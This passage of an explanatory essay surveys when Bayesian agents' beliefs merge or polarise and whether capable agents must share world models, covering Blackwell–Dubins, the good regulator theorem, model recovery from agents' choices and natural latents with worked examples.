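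Suppose Ada has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on a coin's bias, while Cleo strongly expects heads and has a Beta(20, 2) prior. Each estimates the chance of heads as the share of heads among the real flips and the imaginary flips in her prior. Ada's prior contributes 1 head and 1 tail, and Cleo's contributes 20 heads and 2 tails.

| Flips seen | Ada's estimate | Cleo's estimate | Probability Ada gave to the record, divided by Cleo's |
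|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.500 | 0.574 | about 710 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.501 | about 2,460 |

When exactly half of n flips land heads, the gap between the estimates is 9/(n + 22). The ratio in the last column helps explain why the estimates merge. It rises quickly at first because Ada forecast the early flips much better than Cleo did, but it levels off at about 2,500. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, neither can be giving much more probability than the other to the flips that follow. Blackwell and Dubins's condition ensures that the ratio settles at a positive, finite number.

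Two people can both consider every finite run of flips possible and still never converge on the same forecast. If Ada were certain that the chance of heads was exactly 0.5 and Cleo were certain that it was 0.6, both would give every finite run a positive probability, but their forecasts would stay 0.1 apart however many flips they saw. This is because each would give probability zero to the long-run share of heads that the other expects.

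Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. They also point out that the theorem assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational choice do not imply this rule. Two people can satisfy those axioms, start with compatible opinions, and still disagree forever.

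### A source of unknown reliability

The theorem concerns predictions of the evidence, but people often care more about the hypotheses the evidence bears on. Suppose a source issues many independent reports on whether a hypothesis H is true, and is right either 70% or 30% of the time. Ada is 95% confident that the rate is 70%, Ben is 95% confident that it is 30%, and both start with a credence of 1/2 in H.

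The source says "H" in 70% of a very long series of reports. There are two ways this could happen:

- H is true and the source is usually right. Ada's prior for this is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.
- H is false and the source is usually wrong. Ada's prior for this is 0.025, and Ben's is 0.475.

After renormalising, Ada's credence in H is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.05. They began to diverge with the first report of "H", which took Ada to 0.68 and Ben to 0.32. More reports can't bring them back together, because both explanations give every future report the same probability, so Bayes' theorem leaves each agent's odds between the explanations unchanged.

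Before each report, Ada and Ben gave the same probability to its being "H", and by the end that probability was 70%. Their predictions satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, but their credences in H end up 0.90 apart. Statisticians would say that the reports do not identify H, because a world where H is true and a world where it is false would produce the same data.

Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, also finds that disagreement persists among Bayesians who are uncertain, and disagree, about how biased their public information is. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, describe a case that may have worked this way. In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified before a Senate committee about her accusation against him. In a poll before the hearing, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed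 Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. A few days later, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Bayesians with different prior views about the two witnesses could have moved apart in the same way, though the polls do not show that anyone reasoned as a Bayesian.

### Small doubts about the evidence

Ada and Ben started with opposite views of their source, but even people who nearly agree about what their evidence means do not always end up nearly agreeing about H. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*.

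In a version of their example, Ada is 99% sure that a source's accuracy is within 0.005 of 0.70, and Ben is 99% sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.72. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over every accuracy from 0 to 1. Ada's prior for H is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. Suppose the long-run share of "H" reports is 0.70. The source's accuracy is then 0.70 if H is true and 0.30 if H is false. Ada considers an accuracy of 0.70 about 9,900 times as probable as one of 0.30, so she becomes almost certain of H. Ben considers the two equally probable, because both are covered only by the 1% he spread evenly. He therefore concludes that the reports are uninformative about H and stays at 2/3.

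If the share is 0.72, Ben becomes almost certain of H and Ada's credence stays at 1/3. Their final credences differ by at least about 1/3 whatever the share is. Beforehand, each is 99% sure that they will learn whether H is true, and expects that the other will not. The gap remains even if their doubts shrink towards zero, as long as their favoured ranges do not overlap.

Ben treats a share of 0.70 as uninformative, even though he expected 0.72, because his favoured range has sharp edges. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the result depends on how credence falls off away from the expected accuracy. Agreement survives small doubts if the tails are exponential, as in a normal distribution, but not if they are polynomial, as in a Pareto distribution, because the relative credence in two distant accuracies can then stay fixed while the total doubt shrinks. Even so, the remaining disagreement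 can be small. If Ben's credence fell with the inverse square of the distance from 0.72, he would consider a share of 0.70 to be 441 times as probable if H were true as if it were false.

The disagreement can also take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the doubts are small enough, the two people's credences come close together and stay close for long periods before they separate. In this example, a share of 0.70 is two standard errors away from 0.72 only after about 2,100 reports.

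Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some doubt about the reliability of evidence is reasonable. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may infer that the country has a secret weapons programme, but if they find residue in every building, they should start to suspect their instruments. In the standard model, where everyone is certain how reliable the signals are, the extra findings would only make the inspectors more confident that there was a weapons programme.

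### Which kinds of polarisation are possible

In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters crime. Both sides became more confident in their original views, and many psychologists took this as a sign of irrationality. But in simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found that such polarisation was relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

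Nielsen and Stewart give the exact condition for it. Two people with different credences in a claim move further apart if the evidence is less probable given the claim than given its negation for the person with the lower credence, and more probable for the person with the higher one. In their example, candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party and candidates 3 and 4 to another. Two polling experts give the four candidates these chances of winning the general election:

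- Expert 1: 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4.
- Expert 2: 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6.

Candidates 1 and 3 then win their primaries. Expert 1's credence that the first party will win the election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, because he thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate. Expert 2 thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate of all, so her credence rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake, and the election result will end their disagreement about who will win.

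Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, asks how far such polarisation can go and whether it can last. In the model, two people agree on how probable each piece of evidence is in every state of the world. Suppose the question is whether liberal or conservative policies would be best on the economy and on immigration. Ada gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies on both, 1/8 to conservative policies on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures. Ben swaps the first two probabilities and agrees with Ada on the mixtures.

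They then learn only that the mixtures are wrong. Ada's credence that the best economic policy is liberal rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while Ben's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens for immigration. They move apart on both issues because they have learned that the two go together. Further evidence that cannot distinguish the two remaining possibilities will not change these credences. With two issues and two options on each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can produce lasting polarisation on both.

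| Where the two people move apart | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Along a single scale that covers the whole question | Impossible | Impossible |
| On each of several issues, taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also on joint claims, such as "conservative policies are best on both issues" | Possible | Impossible |
| Also on every other claim that favours the conservative side, such as "a conservative policy is best on at least one issue" | Impossible | Impossible |

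The first row follows a result that Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013. Their result doesn't rule out the earlier example of the unreliable source, because the question in that example also covered the source's reliability.

Endless evidence cannot produce lasting polarisation on the joint claims, because in the long run both people rule out the states that conflict with the evidence and renormalise, which raises their credence in each remaining state. In the policy example, Ada's credence in conservative policies on both issues rises from 1/8 to 1/4, even though she has become more liberal on each issue separately.

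Bayesians who polarise still satisfy the martingale property, which the earlier tests of language models relied on. With the unreliable source, Ada starts at 0.5 and thinks she is equally likely to end at 0.95 or 0.05. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real polarisation often violates this property, because people sort themselves ideologically and their beliefs change in predictable ways. If so, standard Bayesian models can explain why people move apart but not why we can often predict which way each person will move.

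### When the truth is missing or hard to reach

The people in the examples so far all included the true state among their possibilities. If it is missing, a Bayesian generally becomes certain of whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. Robert Berk proved this in 1966, measuring closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a hypothesis scores below the true distribution under logarithmic scoring.

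Suppose Ada considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time, but her coin actually lands heads two-thirds of the time. The divergence is 0.049 for the 80% coin and 0.057 for the fair one, using natural logarithms. This small difference adds up with every flip. After 600 heads in 900 flips, odds that started even are about 1,200 to 1 in favor of the 80% coin. Ada will keep forecasting an 80% chance of heads, although only 67% of the flips have landed heads. If the coin landed heads 65% of the time, she would become equally certain that it was fair.

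Anyone who considers the same two hypotheses as Ada will come to agree with her, whatever their prior, as long as they rule out neither coin, but their shared conclusion will be false. If Cleo instead considers only a fair coin and a 75% coin, she will settle on 0.75, and she and Ada will disagree forever.

A prior that includes the truth may still not lead to it if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. David Freedman showed in 1963 that a prior can give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution and still lead to certainty in a false one. In his example, the data are waiting times for an event that has a 1-in-4 chance of happening on each try, and the Bayesian becomes certain that the chance is 3 in 4. This can happen because distributions that closely match the truth for common outcomes can be badly wrong about rare ones, so every unusually long wait counts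 heavily against them.

Freedman and Persi Diaconis found similar trouble in 1986 in a more ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. With one standard type of prior, the posterior keeps swinging between two wrong values for some error distributions. Such a prior is infinite-dimensional, meaning that no finite list of numbers can specify each of its hypotheses. The bias of a coin is a single number, so ordinary priors on it don't have this problem. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on beliefs, because without them beliefs typically fail to merge.

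### Universal priors and the choice of machine

Solomonoff's prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs, even though it includes every computable process and so seems to solve the problem of missing hypotheses. A sequence that has a 10-bit program on one machine may need a 110-bit program on another.

For a forecaster who only observes, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. If a 100-bit program makes the second machine simulate the first, the second machine's prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the first's does. By Solomonoff's bound, those 100 bits add at most about 35 to the expected total squared error. Two forecasters with different machines will therefore both approach the true probabilities if the process is computable. Over any fixed stretch of data, however, some choice of machine makes the forecasts arbitrarily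 bad.

An agent that acts may never correct a bad prior. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They chose the machine so that most of the prior probability went to worlds where the agent would receive no further reward if it ever departed from a particular routine. Suppose the routine earns 10% of the greatest possible reward, and the agent assigns 95% probability to such a world. The expected reward from trying something else is then at most 5% of the greatest possible, so the agent keeps to its routine and never finds out whether departing from it would end the reward.

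An agent with a different machine might explore and discover there was no threat. Both agents consider every computable world and update correctly, but they never see the same evidence, because what they see depends on what they do. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is admissible when the class of environments is this large, so requiring admissibility would not exclude the agent that never explores.

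### Agents who must predict each other

The condition is hardest to satisfy when an agent has to predict another reasoner. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, forecast each other's moves and choose the best response to their forecasts. Their forecasts become accurate if each player gives some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

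Suppose Ada and Ben repeatedly play a game in which she wins if they choose the same side of a coin and he wins if they choose different sides. Ada assumes that Ben's choice depends only on the last three rounds. She uses the whole record of play to work out which rule he is following, so her own choice can depend on much earlier rounds. If Ben makes the same assumption about Ada, each can be using a strategy that the other has ruled out.

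Considering more strategies may not help, because the best response to a larger set can be more complicated. If Ada considers every computable strategy, her best response may not be computable, and Ben would miss it if he also considered only computable strategies. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, for many repeated games, no set of strategies that meets certain natural richness requirements can also contain the players' best responses.

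In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution that gives the agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The resulting set of strategies includes the best responses of agents who reason about that set, so each agent can have a grain of truth about the others. Since the agents might still fail to explore, the researchers had them occasionally pick a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act on it for a while. The researchers proved that such agents converge to approximate equilibrium, though no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly.

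### Being certain of agreement

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees only that people who meet its condition are certain they will agree. If the actual sequence of events belongs to a set that they gave probability zero, the theorem does not establish whether they will agree.

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot objected that a similar certainty about reaching the truth is a fault in Bayesianism, because it rules out a reasonable modesty about one's own prospects. Suppose a Bayesian watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it contains only finitely many 1s. She is open-minded, so whatever she has seen, some further data would raise her credence that it does above one half, and other data would lower it below. Some sequences would therefore push her credence back and forth across one half forever. Such sequences are typical in a topological sense, yet she must be certain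 that she is not watching one.

A Bayesian can reply that topological size is a poor guide to probability. Sequences in which the share of heads converges are also topologically rare, but hardly anyone doubts that the share will converge if we keep flipping a coin. This reply works well for coins, where we have independent reasons to trust the probabilities, but it is weaker where the prior is the only reason for ignoring the troublesome sequences.

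Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. When there are uncountably many possibilities, everyone must give some of them probability zero, and rational people need not choose the same ones. The condition also does not measure how close two people's credences are. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in a claim are compatible with it, while 0.000001 and 0 are not.

They also prove that under a weaker condition, a person must be certain that she and the other will either reach consensus or polarise. For example, suppose Ada spreads her probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin, while Ben gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half as Ada does. If the coin is fair, Ben will become certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2, but Ada will always give this a probability of zero, as she does for any exact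 value. If the coin isn't fair, they will reach consensus. Ben therefore starts by giving polarisation and consensus a probability of 1/2 each. But even if the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next flip, or the next thousand, will come as close together as one likes, and their lasting disagreement will be about a claim that no finite number of flips could settle.

### When the optimistic thesis holds

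Shared evidence can be relied on to remove differences of prior if several conditions hold together:

1. Neither person rules out what the other thinks possible, and the truth is among the possibilities they consider.
2. The rival hypotheses predict different evidence, and the two people agree on what each predicts or can find out.
3. Both keep seeing the same evidence, whatever either of them does.
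4. If the hypotheses form an infinite-dimensional family, both priors give enough weight to distributions that are close to the truth even about rare outcomes.

Under these conditions, evidence can quickly overcome even extreme priors. Suppose Ada's coin lands heads 80% of the time, but Cleo starts with odds of a million to one that it is fair instead. On average, she needs about 72 flips to reach even odds and another 24 to become 99% confident that the coin is biased.

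People who agree on the likelihoods can also expect, before they see the evidence, that it will bring their beliefs closer together. Liang presents a theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) that covers many such cases. If Ada's prior for the biased coin is 0.5 and Cleo's is 0.1, Ada expects Cleo's credence to average 0.113 after one flip and 0.145 after three. However, three heads in a row would widen the gap between them.

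People who disagree about a source's reliability need evidence about the source itself. Suppose Ada and Ben test their source on 20 questions whose answers they already know, and it gets 14 right. Ben's credence that it is right 70% of the time rises from 0.05 to 0.98. Since 70% of its reports have been "H", his credence in H also rises to 0.98.

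## The view that capable agents must share a world model

Two people's forecasts can converge as they see the same evidence, even if they have different models of what produces it. Another argument for convergence is that if nobody can control a system well without an accurate model of it, then all capable agents in the same world have accurate models of that world. Several theorems support this conclusion, but showing that the agents all have the same model requires further assumptions.

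### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early theorem of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis by proving that a brain, as a regulator for survival, must model its surroundings. By the time *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* appeared, other writers had cited the result more than 1,700 times but still disagreed about what it proves.

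In the theorem, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a heater has a low and a high setting, and half of all days are cold and the rest are mild. On mild days the room reaches 20 degrees on either setting. On cold days it reaches 20 on high but only 17 on low. If a controller picks a setting at random on cold days, the room is at 20 degrees on 75% of days and at 17 on the rest, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the controller always picks high on cold days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

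The proof generalises this by showing that a regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes can always lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the more common outcome. So in any given state, all the actions the best regulator takes lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

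By that definition, a controller that keeps the heater on high every day is a model of the weather, even though it ignores the weather. Richens and colleagues also object that the rule could assign the same action to every state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered those regulators needlessly complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the regulator in their proof knows the system's state perfectly. A device that only copied the state it was shown would count as a model.

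Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a city where rubbish piles up in the streets unless somebody fights it, and where the results of fighting it are uncertain. A regulator that does nothing counts as good by this measure, because the outcome is perfectly predictable. Another commenter replied that minimising entropy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if the outcome variable is chosen suitably, but conceded that Conant and Ashby's proof does not work for that choice.

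### When a regulator has to store a model

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and AI alignment, looked for conditions under which a regulator must store a model, rather than just act as if it had one. In his version, information arrives in two batches. The regulator keeps a summary of the first batch, and the second batch determines which decision it faces.

Suppose Ada watches some flips of her coin, which is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and writes a note about them on a small card. Later, somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin is biased, at a price she can't predict. Her credence that the coin is biased is 0.80 after three heads and 0.72 after two, so at 75p she should buy the ticket in the first case but not in the second. A note that didn't distinguish the two cases could therefore cost her money. The order of heads and tails doesn't affect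 her credence, so recording it would waste space. The shortest note that allows the best decision at every price is equivalent to her posterior.

Wentworth proved that this holds for any regulator under four conditions:

1. It makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
2. It has to carry information from the first batch forward until it decides.
3. It carries forward as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
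4. For any two different posteriors it might reach, at least one possible decision has a different best answer under each.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. If the price were always 50p, Ada would only need to record whether her credence was above one half. The first and third conditions are unrealistic, since real agents make mistakes and remember things they will never need. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a simpler version of Wentworth's result, in which the regulator has imperfect knowledge, to allow for noise in the outcome.

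Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, avoid these conditions by weakening the notion of a model. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can list the combinations of thermostat state and room state from which the temperature will always stay in that range. When the thermostat is in a given state, the observer can interpret it as believing that the room is in one of the states listed with that thermostat state. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, such as that the room could be in any state, and two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. The theorem therefore can't show that capable agents have much in common.

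### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require the agent to do more than regulate, but it need not be optimal. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

A basic goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and a goal can also include alternatives, any of which counts as success. As before, n is the maximum depth of the goals, and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

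Suppose researchers want to know what a robot has learned about a lift. Whenever the robot presses the button, the doors open at the next step with probability 0.3. The researchers can't look inside the robot, but they can give it goals and watch its first move. They ask it to do either of the following:

- Turn left, then press the button 50 times, with the doors opening at most k times.
- Turn right, then press the button 50 times, with the doors opening more than k times.

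Turning doesn't affect the doors, but it commits the robot to one of the alternatives. The researchers start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time. At first the robot should turn right, since more than k openings are very likely. The probability of at most 14 openings is 0.45, and the probability of at most 15 is 0.57, so an ideal robot first turns left when k = 15. The researchers divide 15 by 50 to get 0.30.

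A less reliable robot gives a less exact estimate. With δ = 0.3, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative is at least 70% as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

Each press involves two sub-goals, pressing the button and getting the required result, and the turn adds one more, so 50 presses require a depth of 101. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the researchers can recover all the probabilities that govern the environment. Richens and colleagues proved that for a true probability P, the error is at most

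sqrt(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Making the goals a hundred times as long reduces the largest possible error by a factor of ten. The third row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Even so, its choices on goals of that length reveal the probability to within about 0.02.

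In the last row, the possible error is larger than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen. If the lift jams on 1% of presses, there is a 61% chance of no jams in 50 presses. A robot that knew the jam rate would therefore bet on no jams, as would a robot that believed the lift could never jam.

The theorem directly challenges Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour is possible without an internal model. Engineers can train an agent without giving it a model, but if it becomes competent at long goals of this kind, anyone who can question it can extract a model from its choices. So no agent can be reliably competent at such goals in a world whose workings it cannot learn.

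The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. A robot that must choose between "at most 15 openings" and "more than 15" is practically estimating the probability that the doors will open. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of goals, and that other sets would probably work too. But every goal in their set is of this type, and a robot could run ordinary errands for years without facing one. The researchers also note that they have proved only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

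### Agents with only immediate goals

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is perfect at any goal it must achieve at the next step, but has no guaranteed competence beyond that, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

If a lift has two buttons that work equally well, either one is an optimal choice for an agent that wants the doors to open at the next step, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. More generally, an agent with immediate goals needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how good that action is. The probabilities start to matter when the agent has to weigh several uncertain steps against each other.

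### The experiment

To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. Then they used a simplified version of the questioning procedure to estimate every transition probability. This table gives the average error for some of the combinations they tried:

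| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Each agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. Using longer goals soon stopped improving the recovered models, probably because the remaining errors were the agents' own. An agent trained for 10,000 steps would have seen each of the 100 state-action pairs only about 100 times.

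The agents in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, and the questioning procedure recovered that model from their choices alone. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates failures. But because these agents were already known to have a model, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent trained without one will acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

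In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the original assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin before turning left or right would succeed half the time, because exactly one of the two outcomes for the doors must occur. That is always at least half the best achievable rate, so an agent with δ = 0.5 can pass while knowing nothing about the lift. Cifuentes proved that with δ below 0.5, the probabilities can still be estimated from the agent's choices, though less precisely. For δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

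The second assumption was that the agent always sees the state it is in. Cifuentes showed that the result for random agents holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof require very little navigation. There is no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out.

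The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions that work, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. Asked to choose between the doors opening once and staying shut three times in a row, the robot compares 0.3 with 0.7³, which is 0.34, and picks the run of failures. Four failures in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so against those the robot picks the single opening. These two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318. Each alternative in these questions is a single sequence, whereas "at most 15 openings" covers a huge number of sequences, so the simpler questions partly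 answer the complaint that the original goals were too contrived.

### Changes to the environment require causal knowledge

Besides new goals, an agent may have to cope with changes in its environment. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables influence which others.

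Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a ship's captain tracks the air pressure and the barometer reading, which always change together. To plan for any goal on an ordinary voyage, she needs to know only how probable each pair of values is after each action. Those probabilities are the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. But if a passenger turns the needle by hand, she needs to know which one moves the other to decide whether to prepare for a storm.

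In the example of the machine with the red and blue lights, Ada's coin model and Ben's urn model gave identical forecasts until an engineer forced a draw. An agent that had to forecast well after forced draws would need to know which model was right, so agents that are robust to such changes agree about more than agents that only predict. But this theorem, too, takes the list of variables as given.

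### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth recalls that his hypothesis about where the variables come from began with trying to understand agency in bacteria. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, even though their actual models of the bacterium are simple dynamical ones.

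John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, the physical world can be summarized, because most details of a system don't noticeably affect things far away. Second, the summaries that matter at a distance correspond to the concepts people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of minds would learn approximately the same summaries. If the hypothesis is true, an alien or an AI system would probably have something close to our concepts of a tree or a wheel.

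Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise by defining natural latents. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Divide the observations into two parts. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, neither part of the observations carries further information about the other.
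- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas is an example of a natural latent. In a sealed box of air that has been left to settle, two separate cubic millimetres each contain about 25 million billion molecules. Someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the speeds of the molecules in one cube by measuring those in the other, so temperature satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because the average energy of the molecules in either cube determines the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. The speed of a single molecule in the first cube is not a natural latent, because nobody could work it out from the second cube.

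### Translating between two agents

Suppose two agents give the same probability to every possible set of observations but use different latents to explain them. If the first agent's latent satisfies redundancy and the second agent's satisfies mediation, then the value of the second agent's latent determines the value of the first agent's.

The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of the second agent's latent, the two parts of the observations are independent, by mediation. By redundancy, the first agent's latent can be read from either part, and the two readings always agree. Independent readings can always agree only if neither can vary, so the second agent's latent determines the first agent's. If both latents are natural, the argument works in both directions, and each agent can translate the other's concept into its own. Wentworth and Lorell proved that small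 violations of the conditions introduce only a correspondingly small error into the result.

Ada and Ben can apply this theorem to their machine by dividing a very long record of the lights into odd-numbered and even-numbered runs. Ada's latent is the bias of the coin, and Ben's is the share of reds at which the urn settles. They can work out both values from either half of the record, and given either value, the two halves are independent. Both latents are therefore natural, and translating between them is easy because Ada's bias always equals Ben's settled share. Ada and Ben still disagree about what a forced draw would do, because the theorem covers only the probabilities of what they passively observe.

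If the machine runs only twice, Ada and Ben lose even this much agreement. Ada can still explain the connection between the runs by a hidden bias, but she can't learn the bias from either run. Ben can explain it without a hidden quantity, by saying that the first colour directly affects the second draw. Neither the bias nor the first colour can be worked out from the other. The theorem applies only where natural latents exist, and they are most likely to exist where many separate observations carry the same information.

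### From accurate models to the same model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies one kind of convergence. If two agents meet its conditions with δ = 0.1 at a depth of 101, the models recovered from their choices can differ by at most 0.15 on an outcome with a probability of 0.5. At a depth of 10,001, the maximum difference is 0.015. These limits hold however engineers built or trained the agents, and whatever priors the agents started with.

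The models converge because the agents succeed in the actual environment, not because each agent is consistent. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure also works on an agent that acts competently given its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs, which could be completely different from those of another such agent.

However, Richens and colleagues take the set of states as given, so their theorem shows that agents share predictions about those states, not that they share concepts. Consider two robots in the same house, one with goals about which room it is in and the other with goals about how bright its surroundings are. If the current state in each set is enough to predict later states in that set, the theorem applies to each robot separately. The first must learn how its actions take it from room to room, and the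 second how its actions change the light. Both models can be accurate even if the second robot has no concept of a room.

Even two agents with the same states could organise their knowledge differently. In the experimental environment, one agent could store all 2,000 transition probabilities in a table, while another could store a few regularities and calculate each probability when needed. The questioning procedure would recover the same probabilities from both. The second agent might do much better in a similar but unfamiliar environment, and a researcher could not tell this from the recovered probabilities.

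Natural latents could close part of this gap, because they give agents a reason to share variables that nobody chose for them. For example, both robots might end up with temperature as a variable if their observations overlapped enough. But the theorem assumes that the agents already give the same probabilities to the same observations, divided into the same parts, which may not be true of agents with different senses or purposes. The theorem also does not require an agent to represent a natural latent separately. A robot that tracked the speed of every molecule would have enough information to calculate the temperature but might never do so.

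Whether most human concepts are natural latents is an empirical question. Temperature is an easy case because physicists know the probability distribution of the molecules' speeds. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for the observations behind "tree" or "money", so for these concepts the hypothesis has to be tested by examining what minds and machines learn.

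## The view that world models depend on goals, senses and limits

Some researchers expect the world models of capable agents to differ as much as those of the two robots that tracked rooms and brightness. An agent has limited memory and time, so it has to leave most of the world out of its model, and what it leaves out may depend on its goals, senses and limits.

### Modelling only what pays

Engineers often build a planning agent by training a model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible, then letting the agent plan with it. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that this can waste an agent's limited capacity, because the planner needs to model only what affects its rewards.

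Suppose a workshop contains one object, which is either red or blue and either heavy or light. Every minute a robot must either repaint the object, which changes its colour 80% of the time, or swap its filling, which changes its weight 90% of the time. One robot earns £1 for every minute the object is red. It can always choose the best action using a model with only two states, red and blue. When the object is blue it repaints, and when the object is red it swaps the filling, which leaves the colour unchanged. A second robot earns £1 for every minute the object is heavy, and it can always choose the best action using only the states heavy and light. The two models have nothing in common, since the object's colour gives no clue to its weight.

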